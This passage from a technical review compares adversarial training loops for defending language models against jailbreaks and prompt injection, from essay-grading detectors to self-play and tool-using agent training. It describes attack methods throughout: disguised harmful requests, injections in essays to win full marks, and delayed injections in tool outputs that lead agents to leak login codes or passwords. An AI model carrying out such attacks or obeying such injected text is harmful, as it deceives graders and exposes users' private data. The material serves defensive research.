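The handwritten prompt detected 64% of the students' injections and cleared 91% of the harmless essays. Llama Guard, a general safeguard for conversations with language models, detected 61% and cleared 81%. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, detected 54% and cleared 73%. The loop's final prompt caught far more injections than any of the three but raised slightly more false alarms than the handwritten prompt.

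This comparison may be unfair to the handwritten prompt, which the researchers adapted from the course. The injected essays in the test had all received full marks without being caught by a defense, apparently the one used in that course. If so, the test consisted of attacks that had already got past a similar prompt.

The long contest between attack and defense prompts accounts for a fairly small part of the result. The first two rounds produced 88% of the total gain, raising the detection rate to 0.68 and then 0.75. The remaining six rounds added 0.09, or about 13 of the 143 essays. The starting prompt was also easy to improve because it looked for essays that were off topic, and any reasonable rewrite that mentioned grading might have produced much of the first jump.

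The test also provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to the defense. The students' injections were fixed, and the students never saw the loop's detection prompts. The loop's attacks did change, but the table scores them only against the handwritten prompt. By the sixth round, they evaded that prompt every time and received full marks, although it caught 64% of the students' injections. The reported results omit how often the final detection prompt catches the final attacks, which would be the most direct measure of the outcome. Even a high detection rate would need to be confirmed with new attackers.

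The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed. Without the buffer, progress was slower and the detection rate fell by about 5%. With only one feedback route per player, the defender's final performance fell by over 10%. In the comparison most relevant to an attack-defense loop, the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks. It overfitted to the set and caught fewer new attacks, which supports the case for a changing opponent. The paper plots this result but gives no number for it in the text.

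The final detection prompt, developed on GPT-4.1-mini, worked much better on some models than on others. With the prompt unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 98% of the injections, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 39% and GPT-4.1-nano 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's result is partly due to the model itself, which already detected 62% with the starting prompt.

Running the loop separately on each model worked better. After four rounds of its own, Flash-Lite detected 89%, though its clearance rate fell from 98% to 81%. GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose from 9% to 90%, while its clearance rate fell from 100% to 84%. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 34% detection. A prompt from a loop is partly fitted to the model it was developed on, so anyone who switches models needs to test it again or repeat the loop.

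### When most essays are harmless

In the test, 143 of 243 essays contained an injection. A real class would probably have a much smaller share, and this changes what an alarm means. If b is the share of essays with an injection, the share of alarms that are correct is

b · (detection rate) / [b · (detection rate) + (1 − b) · (1 − clearance rate)].

Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays (5%) contain an injection. With a detection rate of 0.84 and a clearance rate of 0.89, the detector flags 42 of those 50 essays and 11% of the 950 harmless ones, or about 104. Only 42 of its 146 alarms are correct, or about 29%, compared with about 92% in the test set.

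The handwritten prompt would find 32 of the 50 injections and raise about 86 false alarms, so 27% of its alarms would be correct. The prompt from the loop would catch 10 more cheaters but wrongly flag 19 more honest students. Switching to it may be worthwhile if a teacher rereads every flagged essay, but not if a flag leads directly to a penalty.

Equal weights in the defense score suit such a class poorly. In 1,000 essays, one percentage point of detection affects half an essay, while one point of clearance affects nine and a half. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the clearance rate would have to be almost 96%. The formula in *AEGIS* allows a heavier weight on clearance, so a school could rerun the loop with weights that match its own situation.

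### Prompt defenses against jailbreaks

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) uses a loop to find a defensive string of 20 tokens. The operator adds the string after the user's message, which should make the model refuse harmful requests even when a jailbreak is present. Unlike *AEGIS*, this method needs access to the model's weights because it searches with gradients.

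In the inner part of the objective, the attacker takes a harmful request and chooses the jailbreak x̃ that minimizes the adversarial loss, −log p(harmful answer | x̃). In the outer part, the defender chooses the string that minimizes the safe loss, −log p(refusal | x̃), for that jailbreak. For example, raising the probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the safe loss from 1.61 to 0.11.

The program optimized the defensive string on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, using 25 harmful requests. Every 50 steps, it applied the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss against the current string. It chose from a fixed collection of handwritten jailbreaks and from new attacks generated each time by GCG, a gradient-based search for token strings, and PAIR, which has a language model revise its own attempts. Between these updates, it used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for the string,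 calculated the actual loss for a random sample of them, and kept the best.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the string reduced PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, although the researchers had optimized it on Llama-2. On Llama-2, it reduced the success rates of all three attacks to 0%, but none had exceeded 4% before. When Zhou and colleagues let PAIR adapt to the string on Vicuna, an open model, the attack's success rate rose only from 16% to 20%.

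The string reduced attacks less on HarmBench, a larger benchmark with more kinds of harmful request. Averaged over six attacks, the success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to new attacks and new kinds of request. New attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because PAIR was among the attacks used to optimize the string, yet its success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The different requests, or other differences between the benchmarks, must account for much of the gap.

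The string slightly lowered performance in ordinary use. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations on a ten-point scale, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Scores on MMLU hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but the models sometimes mentioned the string when answering short requests. The researchers suggest adding it only to longer messages.

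*Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) describes a loop that changes only prompts. The loop first runs a collection of handwritten jailbreaks against the defender. An attacking model compares the jailbreaks that worked with those that failed, and improves the failures based on what made the others succeed. An assistant model then analyzes all the successful jailbreaks, old and new, and writes safety instructions that become the defender's system prompt for the next round.

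This defender's task is harder than that of the detector in *AEGIS* because it must answer the user as well as recognize attacks. Its instructions are readable, so a developer can check and correct them, which is hardly possible with Zhou and colleagues' 20 tokens.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt-level loop changes a model's input but not its weights, and the model's output depends on both. A prompt can supply facts, definitions and examples, and can make one of the model's existing behaviors more likely. It can also change how readily a detector raises an alarm, as the instruction to report any doubtful essay probably did. But how well the model applies these instructions depends on its weights. GPT-4.1-nano still missed two thirds of the injections after its own loop, while GPT-5-mini missed a tenth.

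Zhou and colleagues believe that their string strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, and the jailbreak results fit this account. They found that optimizing the string took about one-eighth as much computation as optimizing a GCG attack string. On Vicuna, which had little safety training, the string reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks only from 79% to 70%. Rephrasing the request before the model answered it reduced the rate to 15%.

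A defense prompt is also exposed to the attacks it is meant to detect. The detector in *AEGIS* reads its instructions and the student's essay as one stretch of text, so an injection aimed at the grader can also influence the detector. A better detection prompt also doesn't make the grader harder to manipulate. The injections in the test essays had all led the grader to give full marks, and the 16% that the final detector missed could do so again.

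## Loops that train the models: harmful requests in conversation

Training the defender's weights, unlike rewriting its prompt, can change how the model responds to a harmful request regardless of the surrounding instructions. The program in *AEGIS* ends with a pool of specific attack prompts, whereas training the attacker's weights teaches it how to write them, so it can disguise a new request in a single pass.

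### The first training games

MART (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) alternated attacks on a model with safety training over several rounds. It relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate selected examples. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), Zheng, Guo and colleagues object that this makes it hard to balance the attacker's and defender's abilities. Ma and colleagues (2023) studied the theory of a game in which separate models attack and defend over several turns of conversation.

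Zheng and colleagues trained both sides with reinforcement learning, on the objective

max over π, min over μ: J = E[r(x, y) − R_div(x)],

where the attacker μ writes the prompt x and the defender π writes the response y. The reward r is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is safe. R_div is a diversity reward, which rises as x becomes less similar to the attacker's earlier prompts in wording and meaning. Since the attacker minimizes J, it gains by lowering r and also by raising R_div. Suppose one attack lowers r to 0.2 but resembles earlier attacks, with R_div = −0.8, while a fresher attack reaches only r = 0.3, with R_div = −0.4. The first gives J = 1.0 and the second J = 0.7, so training favors the fresher attack even though it works less well.

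The diversity reward lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than the game itself did. On 2,000 prompts from a collection of successful attacks released by Anthropic, a defender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed list had an ASR of 10.9%. Training with the game reduced this to 9.3%, and adding the diversity reward reduced it to 4.5%. The pattern was similar on two other sets of harmful prompts.

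### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, uses a single model as attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a round as follows:

1. The program draws a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Half of the seeds are harmful. The other half are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files rather than one that deletes them.
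2. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become stealthier but keep its aim, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay innocent.
3. The same model receives the defender's instructions and the rewritten request, and responds.
4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labels the request as harmful or harmless, the response as harmful or harmless, and the response as a refusal or not.
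5. The program calculates a reward for each role and updates the model's weights.

In both roles, the model reasons before it answers, and the program hides this reasoning from the opponent, so the attacker can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan. The harmless seeds are essential because a defender that received only harmful requests could win every round by refusing.

The main reward has two parts. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The last column of the table uses h = 1 and r = 0.5, the values that *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses for a very similar reward.

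| Rewritten request | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward with h = 1, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r | −h − r | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − r | −h + r | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r | h + r | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r | −h − r | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r | −h + r | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + r | h − r | −0.5 |

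With these values and an equal mix of requests, a perfect defender averages 1.5, one that refuses everything averages 1.0, and one that complies with everything averages zero. The reward discourages over-refusal, but much less than it discourages harmful answers.

Both roles also earn a small reward for separating their reasoning from their answer in the required format. The attacker earns another if the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the seed, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced. These extra rewards make the full game slightly different from the zero-sum game for which Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem.

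The same model plays attacker and defender, and the two roles get opposite rewards, so the program normalizes rewards separately for each role. Suppose three of four attacks fail, and the winner of each round gets 1.5 and the loser −1.5. The attacker's rewards average −0.75, with a standard deviation of 1.30. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the successful attack and −0.58 for each failure. The defender's values have the opposite signs. In each role, the values add up to zero. If the program normalized both roles together, every win would count as +1 and every loss as −1. The attacker's values would then add up to −2 and the defender's to +2, so training would tend to suppress whatever the model wrote as an attacker and reinforce whatever it wrote as a defender. Liu and colleagues found separate normalization critical for training a single model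 in both roles.

Reinforcement learning alone can make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the training also includes supervised learning on 30,000 ordinary requests paired with the original model's responses.

### What the changing opponent added

The most informative test compares self-play with training against fixed attacks, both starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the ASR on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, which contain disguised harmful requests, and on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people have used in practice. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4o's, so higher is better. All figures are percentages.

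| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, with supervised examples | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| Self-play without private reasoning or supervised examples | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 37.7 |

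With supervised examples, training against fixed attacks reduced the attack success rate on WildGuardTest from 16.9% to 12.2%, and self-play reduced it to 8.0%. The fixed attacks therefore account for about half of the total improvement. Self-play had a larger advantage over fixed attacks on WildJailbreak, but none on DAN.

The supervised examples restored the model's conversational ability but raised the self-play defender's ASR on all three tests. On this model, the version without private reasoning (last row) kept its conversational ability without any supervised examples and resisted more attacks than the complete method. Liu and colleagues still defend private reasoning on the grounds that it leads to more varied attacks and fewer unnecessary refusals, especially with Llama models.

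Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training against fixed attacks because the model also has to write the attacks. It needed no extra GPU memory. When training included supervised examples, the difference disappeared. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play then took 3 hours 32 minutes, and training against fixed attacks took 3 hours 35 minutes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models against outside attack methods. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play reduced PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and that of AutoDAN, another automated search, from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan an attack over several turns of conversation and another model to carry it out. It still succeeded 66% of the time after training, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single requests, which may explain the small improvement, although X-Teaming's success rate fell further on the smallest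 model in the study, from 88% to 62%.

These tests used judges other than WildGuard, the training judge, so a defender that had only learned to satisfy WildGuard should not have improved on them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did slightly better on most safety tests than the version trained with WildGuard.

### An attacker with prior training

MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses separate weights for the attacker and the defender. The attacker learns to write attacks before the adversarial training begins, because safety-trained models such as Llama-3.1-8B often refuse to rewrite harmful requests and so make poor attackers at first.

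The preparation uses SorryBench, a dataset with 440 harmful requests and 8,800 disguised versions of them. The disguises follow 20 strategies, including role-play, appeals to authority and translation. The dataset doesn't explain how each disguise was created, so Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasoning. They then trained the attacker to reproduce both the reasoning and the disguised request.

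Training alternates between the defender and the attacker every 15 steps. While the defender trains, the attacker's weights stay fixed. The attacker writes one attack per seed, the defender gives four responses, and training favors the responses that score above their average. While the attacker trains, the defender's weights stay fixed. The attacker writes four attacks per seed, and training favors the ones that do best against the current defender.

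MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in that it judges whether a refusal was correct by the seed, not the rewritten request, and its reward has no term for keeping the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request, the defender earns 0.5 for answering helpfully and 1.5 for refusing. The attacker loses 0.5 if the defender answers and 1.5 if it refuses. Losing 0.5 is the attacker's best available result against a defender that refuses every truly harmful request. MAGIC instructs the attacker to stay on topic, but its reward gives the attacker some incentive to drift toward harmless requests and the defender some incentive to refuse them.

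In the main results, training Qwen2.5-7B with MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam's released model. Outside attacks also succeeded less often. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, compared with 31.9% for Self-RedTeam. X-Teaming again remained effective, with at least one of its ten strategies working for 85.4% of the harmful goals, down from 94.9%.

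The 7-billion-parameter model made these gains with little loss of performance in ordinary use. The 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score, however, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, and the share of harmless requests it answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

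| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests styled as jailbreaks | Harmless requests in XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker, only plain requests | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Prepared attacker, then kept fixed | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full method | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

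Every reduced version resisted more of these jailbreaks than the full method did, so the table does not support the claim that a learning attacker makes the defender harder to jailbreak. The learning attacker did make the defender more discriminating, in that it refused fewer harmless requests, and better at conversation. The model in the second row, trained only on plain requests, answered almost every plainly worded harmless request but only half of those styled as jailbreaks, so it seems to have learned to treat elaborate wording as a warning sign.

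### Swapped rewards instead of opposite ones

In a zero-sum game, anything bad for the defender is good for the attacker. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to produce gibberish, because the defender has neither refused properly nor helped. But learning not to produce gibberish doesn't teach the defender to recognize harmful requests.

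Their method, AdvGame, keeps the defender's goals and rewards the attacker for the opposite outcomes. On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information, and the attacker scores if the defender complies. On a harmless seed, the defender should comply, and the attacker scores if the defender deflects. Gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection, so it no longer benefits either side. To succeed, the attacker must make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

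AdvGame also replaces numerical scores with comparisons. For each seed, the attacker writes two versions, and the judge discards any that change the seed's meaning. The defender responds twice to each remaining version, and the judge picks the better response of each pair. The judge then compares the two attacks using these better responses, so the attacker in effect trains against a defender slightly better than the current one.

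Each comparison yields a winner w and a loser l, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(β · log[(p(w)/p₀(w)) / (p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the starting model, σ the function 1/(1 + e^−z), and β = 0.1. This is called direct preference optimization (DPO). At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the ratio in the square brackets is 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. Both models learn at the same time. The texts for comparison come from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

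AdvGame reduced the WildJailbreak ASR for Qwen2.5-7B from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 41.1%. AdvGame left performance on ordinary tasks about the same or better. It also reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG, whose attack strings are unreadable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against the model trained with Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for readable attacks and leave unreadable ones to filters that flag improbable text.

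The results on Llama-3.1-8B were weaker. The ASR on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the model answered 69.9% of the harmless requests styled as jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop in compliance to the Llama attacker, which they consider too weak to produce a wide range of deceptive but harmless requests.

The next table shows what happened on Qwen2.5-7B when they changed one part of AdvGame at a time. All figures are ASRs in percent.

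| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Here, training the attacker did improve resistance, halving the ASR on WildJailbreak, but the other two parts mattered much more. Much of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam may therefore come from its judge and its more stable training rather than from the game. The result may differ from MAGIC's ablation because AdvGame's fixed attacker never learned to jailbreak, while MAGIC's had already been trained on thousands of disguised requests, which left less for further training to add.

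The table shows the ASR, in percent, that each research team reported on the disguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest. Results from different papers cannot be ranked directly.

| Measured by | Original Qwen2.5-7B | With Self-RedTeam | With the team's own newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.3 | 17.9 | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 (MAGIC) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 (AdvGame) |

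The original model is the same in all three rows, but its ASR varies by more than eight percentage points, probably in large part because the teams used different judges. Comparisons within each row are fairer, and both newer methods beat Self-RedTeam by a wide margin. The difference of about one point between MAGIC and AdvGame is not meaningful.

### One set of weights or two

The main advantage of using a single model is that training it takes less memory and fewer processors than training two. MAGIC used four GPUs for each role, and Zheng and colleagues list the need for a second model as a limitation of their method. With shared weights, a developer can add self-play to an existing training program without preparing and storing a separate attacker. The attacker and defender also start with the same general ability, although this does not make them equally good at their tasks.

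The main argument for using two models is that training one model for both roles can push the same weights in opposite directions. Suppose the attacker's reward would raise a certain weight by 0.3 and the defender's would lower it by 0.2. In a shared model, the weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for the attacker and the wrong direction for the defender, while separate models allow both changes in full. Wen and colleagues consider such conflicts inevitable. It is less clear how much they matter, since a model can also learn to behave differently under different instructions, and Self-RedTeam's models became safer despite any conflict. WildGuardTest ASR fell from 47.8% to 13.8% even for a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed.

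Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This is true if writing attacks counts as harmful behavior, but it doesn't mean the model will also answer them, because disguising a request for dangerous instructions takes different knowledge from writing them. However, whoever releases a shared model also releases a trained attacker, and users may find a way to prompt it into that role.

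When the attacker and defender are separate models, each can start from a model suited to its role. In their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used an attacker without safety training because the ordinary version refused to write attacks. A shared model would have to learn to write attacks as the attacker while still refusing harmful requests as the defender.

None of the comparisons between these methods isolates the effect of sharing weights. MAGIC differs from Self-RedTeam in its attacker's preparation, its judge and its training schedule. One version of AdvGame comes closer, since it uses numerical scores and a reinforcement-learning method similar to Self-RedTeam's. Its WildJailbreak ASR on Qwen2.5-7B was 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full AdvGame method. But this version both separates the models and swaps the attacker's rewards, so either change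 could explain the improvement over Self-RedTeam. A clean test would train the same loop twice and change only whether the attacker and defender share weights.

Training separate attacker and defender models does not guarantee a good result either. Lifelong Safety Alignment (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the two in alternation. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released defender, only 0.1% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the defender answered just 11.2% of the harmless requests styled as jailbreaks.

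The question of sharing hardly arises when the defender is a guard that only classifies text. *DuoGuard* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains an attack generator and a safety classifier against each other through repeated rounds of DPO. A guard can protect a model whose weights the developer cannot change, but it does not make the model itself more resistant to attacks, and the same is true of the detector in *AEGIS*.

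A separate attacker is also useful after training. Wen and colleagues had theirs rewrite 600 harmful requests, once each, and sent the results to models it had not trained against. The ASR was 64.2% on Mistral-7B and 31.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.8% and 24.7% for rewrites by the untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. Testing that defender only with the attacker it had trained against would therefore have slightly underestimated its vulnerability to an untrained one.

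## Loops that train the models: agents that read untrusted content

A chatbot usually only has to refuse a harmful request, but an agent also has a task to finish. It works through tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a terminal, and reads the text each tool returns before choosing its next step. Anyone who can email the user, or post a review on a page the agent will open, can put an indirect prompt injection into that text.

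### What tools change

The attacker in these loops controls only part of what the agent reads. GPT-Red, the attacking model that Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI, can edit a single tool response or a few unprotected files. It cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the way a tool works. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) confines its attacker to a field that normally holds outside text, such as the body of an email. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a method whose attacker adds a passage to the web page at every step.

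Agents should be scored separately on whether the attack achieved its goal and whether they completed the user's task. An agent can book the right flight and also forward the user's password, or it can ignore the injection and still book the wrong flight.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested defenders on tool tasks after they had been trained to resist jailbreaks in conversation. Only 2.4% of the adaptive injections succeeded against a defender from Lifelong Safety Alignment, but it completed just 12 of 157 tasks (8%) when it wasn't under attack, so its resistance is of little practical use. MAGIC's defender completed 40 tasks (25%), and 18.6% of the injections succeeded against it. The agent that Zhang and colleagues later trained completed 78% of the tasks before that training, but it has a different base model. It is unclear from the results whether the other two completed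 fewer tasks because they refused them or because they lacked the skill.

### One episode, from request to scores

The following example is invented, but it follows the rules of CoER's training environment.

1. The program sets up a simulated shop. The user wants a certain kettle, and the attacker's goal is to have the agent send the user's one-time login code to an outside address. The program marks two places where the attacker may write, a product review and a delivery notice.
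2. The agent searches for the kettle, and the tool returns a page that contains the review. The program pauses the agent.
3. The attacker receives its goal, the text around the review and a record of the agent's visible actions. It does not see the system prompt or the agent's private reasoning. It writes an injection, the program inserts it, and the agent resumes.
4. The agent ignores the injection and goes to the checkout, where the tool returns the delivery notice. The attacker can now see how the agent responded to the first attempt, and it writes a different injection.
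5. The agent sends the code to the outside address and then completes the purchase.
6. Two programs check the record of tool calls or the final state of the shop. One finds that the user has the kettle, the other that the code has leaked.

A test that checked only the purchase would count this episode as a success. In CoER the defender earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, so here it earns −1. The attacker earns 1. Had it failed, it would have earned 0.05 for writing its injections in the required format. Averaged over many attacked episodes, the defender's reward is

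1.2 · (share of tasks completed safely) − 0.8 · ASR − 0.2.

An agent that refuses everything averages −0.2. The untrained agent safely completed 39.6% of the attacked tasks and fell for 41.3% of the attacks, so it would average about −0.06. Refusing everything would therefore lower its average.

On a single hard task, however, giving up can earn more reward than trying. If the agent completes the task safely with probability p and otherwise obeys the injection, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is better than the −0.2 for giving up only if p is above 0.4.

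### ARLAS

ARLAS, released in October 2025, trains separate attacker and agent models on simulated web tasks. The agent's prompt contains made-up private data, such as an address and a password. A program ends the episode as soon as any part of the data appears in one of the agent's tool calls. The table compares ARLAS's rewards with CoER's.

| Outcome | ARLAS agent | ARLAS attacker | CoER defender | CoER attacker |
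|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Task failed, attack failed | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Attack succeeded | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues call their game zero-sum, but both sides lose a point when the task fails. This is useful because the attacker gains nothing by merely disrupting the agent's work. However, the agent loses as much for failing safely as for leaking the password, so it has no incentive to protect the data on a task it cannot complete.

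Both models first imitate successful episodes from a collection of 10,000 produced by larger models, because untrained models win too rarely to learn much from rewards. Then, during reinforcement learning, the agent faces the latest version of the attacker and all earlier ones. The reward comes only at the end of an episode, and the program credits it equally to every action. If the agent leaks a password at the ninth step, training also discourages the eight harmless steps before it.

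With Google's Gemma 3 12B as both attacker and agent, the final attacker obtained private data from the original model in 55% of episodes and from the trained agent in 37%, which is still far too high for an agent that handles passwords. Imitation alone reduced the rate only to 53%, so nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed rose from 38% to 56%, but most of that gain, 12 of the 18 points, came from imitation.

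*AdvSim2Real* (2026) also trains web agents against adaptive injections, using a web world model, which simulates how websites respond to an agent's actions.

### CoDeL: a search for attacks that take effect late

Many test injections are easy to recognize because they contain a command unrelated to the task and call for a harmful tool call immediately. Yang and colleagues took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools, and rewrote them by hand to remove both signs. Each rewrite presents the harmful step as part of a plausible workflow and allows several reasonable tool calls before it. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the target tool the same.

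The rewritten attacks succeeded far more often than the originals. Successes rose from 4 to 26 against the guard model TSGuard, from 7 to 16 against the guard model PIGuard, and from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Wording and timing changed together, so it's unclear from this test which mattered more.

CoDeL, which Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how long an injection takes to divert an agent from its task. The delay is t_dev − t_inj, where t_inj is the step at which the agent could first read the injection and t_dev is the step at which it first departed from its task. This is divided by the length of the episode or of the same task without an attack, whichever is longer, to give a number between 0 and 1. If the longer run has ten steps, an injection that the agent could first read at step 2 and that takes effect at step 5 has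 a normalized delay of 0.3.

The attacker in CoDeL is a tree search. For each task, the tree's top level holds the steps at which an injection could appear, the middle level holds kinds of attack, and the bottom level holds the texts themselves. GLM-5.2, a language model whose weights stay fixed, writes the texts. To choose its next attempt, the program moves down the tree and at each level takes the branch with the highest value of

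(S/N) · L + 1.414 · √(ln M / N),

where N is the number of attacks tried through that branch, S the number that succeeded, L the average delay of the successful ones and M the number tried through the branch above. The right-hand term favors branches that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose two branches have had ten attempts each. In the first, eight attacks succeeded, with an average delay of 0.1. In the second, four succeeded, with an average delay of 0.5. The left-hand terms are 0.08 and 0.20, so the program continues with the less successful branch. An attack that always works immediately scores zero on this term, so the search largely neglects crude attacks even when they still work.

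The defender is trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It first learns from example episodes, including corrected versions of episodes in which it fell for an attack. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, judge models score each step rather than the whole episode. A step gets 2 for refusing the injection, −0.5 if the verdict is unclear and −8 for carrying out the attack. It also gets 1.2 for advancing the user's task, −0.15 for making no progress and −2.5 if it is wasted. The two scores are added, so a step that refuses the injection gets 3.2 if it advances the task and 1.85 if it makes no progress. Badly formatted output lowers the total by up to 0.5.

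Yang and colleagues chose the −8 to penalize obeying an attack especially heavily, but their training method removes much of this effect because it standardizes each part of the reward over eight responses to the same prompt. If six responses refuse and two obey, the safety scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 4.33, so each refusal counts as +0.58 and each failure as −1.73. Scores of 1 and −1 would produce the same values. The size of the penalty matters only if some of the eight verdicts are unclear.

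On AgentDojo, CoDeL reduced the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. The table shows how much of this improvement remained when parts of the method were removed. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ASR | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 43.2 | 63.2 |
| Supervised examples only | 14.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 |
| Fixed attacks in place of the search | 9.7 | 76.2 | 70.4 |
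| Search without the delay score | 7.0 | 80.6 | 75.2 |
| Full method | 4.2 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

Training on the supervised examples alone produced about two thirds of the reduction in ASR but left the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks restored its performance on those tasks. Training against the changing attacker then lowered the ASR by a further 5.5 points, about a sixth of the total reduction.

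In a separate run, Yang and colleagues froze the defender and continued only the search. The attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, but only to about 51% when the search ignored delay. Searching for late attacks therefore also found attacks that succeeded more often, perhaps because it steered GLM-5.2 away from obvious commands.

A full CoDeL run took about 14 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and about $20 in calls to GLM-5.2. The run was this short and inexpensive partly because a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, simulated the tools and judged both outcomes, so errors by that model can affect the scores. The trained agent also had a lower ASR than Meta-SecAlign (8.1% compared with 18.9%) on AutoDojo, a set of attacks that adapt to the defense under test.

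### CoER in three stages

CoER, also from September 2026, trains the attacker's weights as well as the defender's. Both models start as copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and they train in seven kinds of tool environment, including banking, shopping and GitHub.

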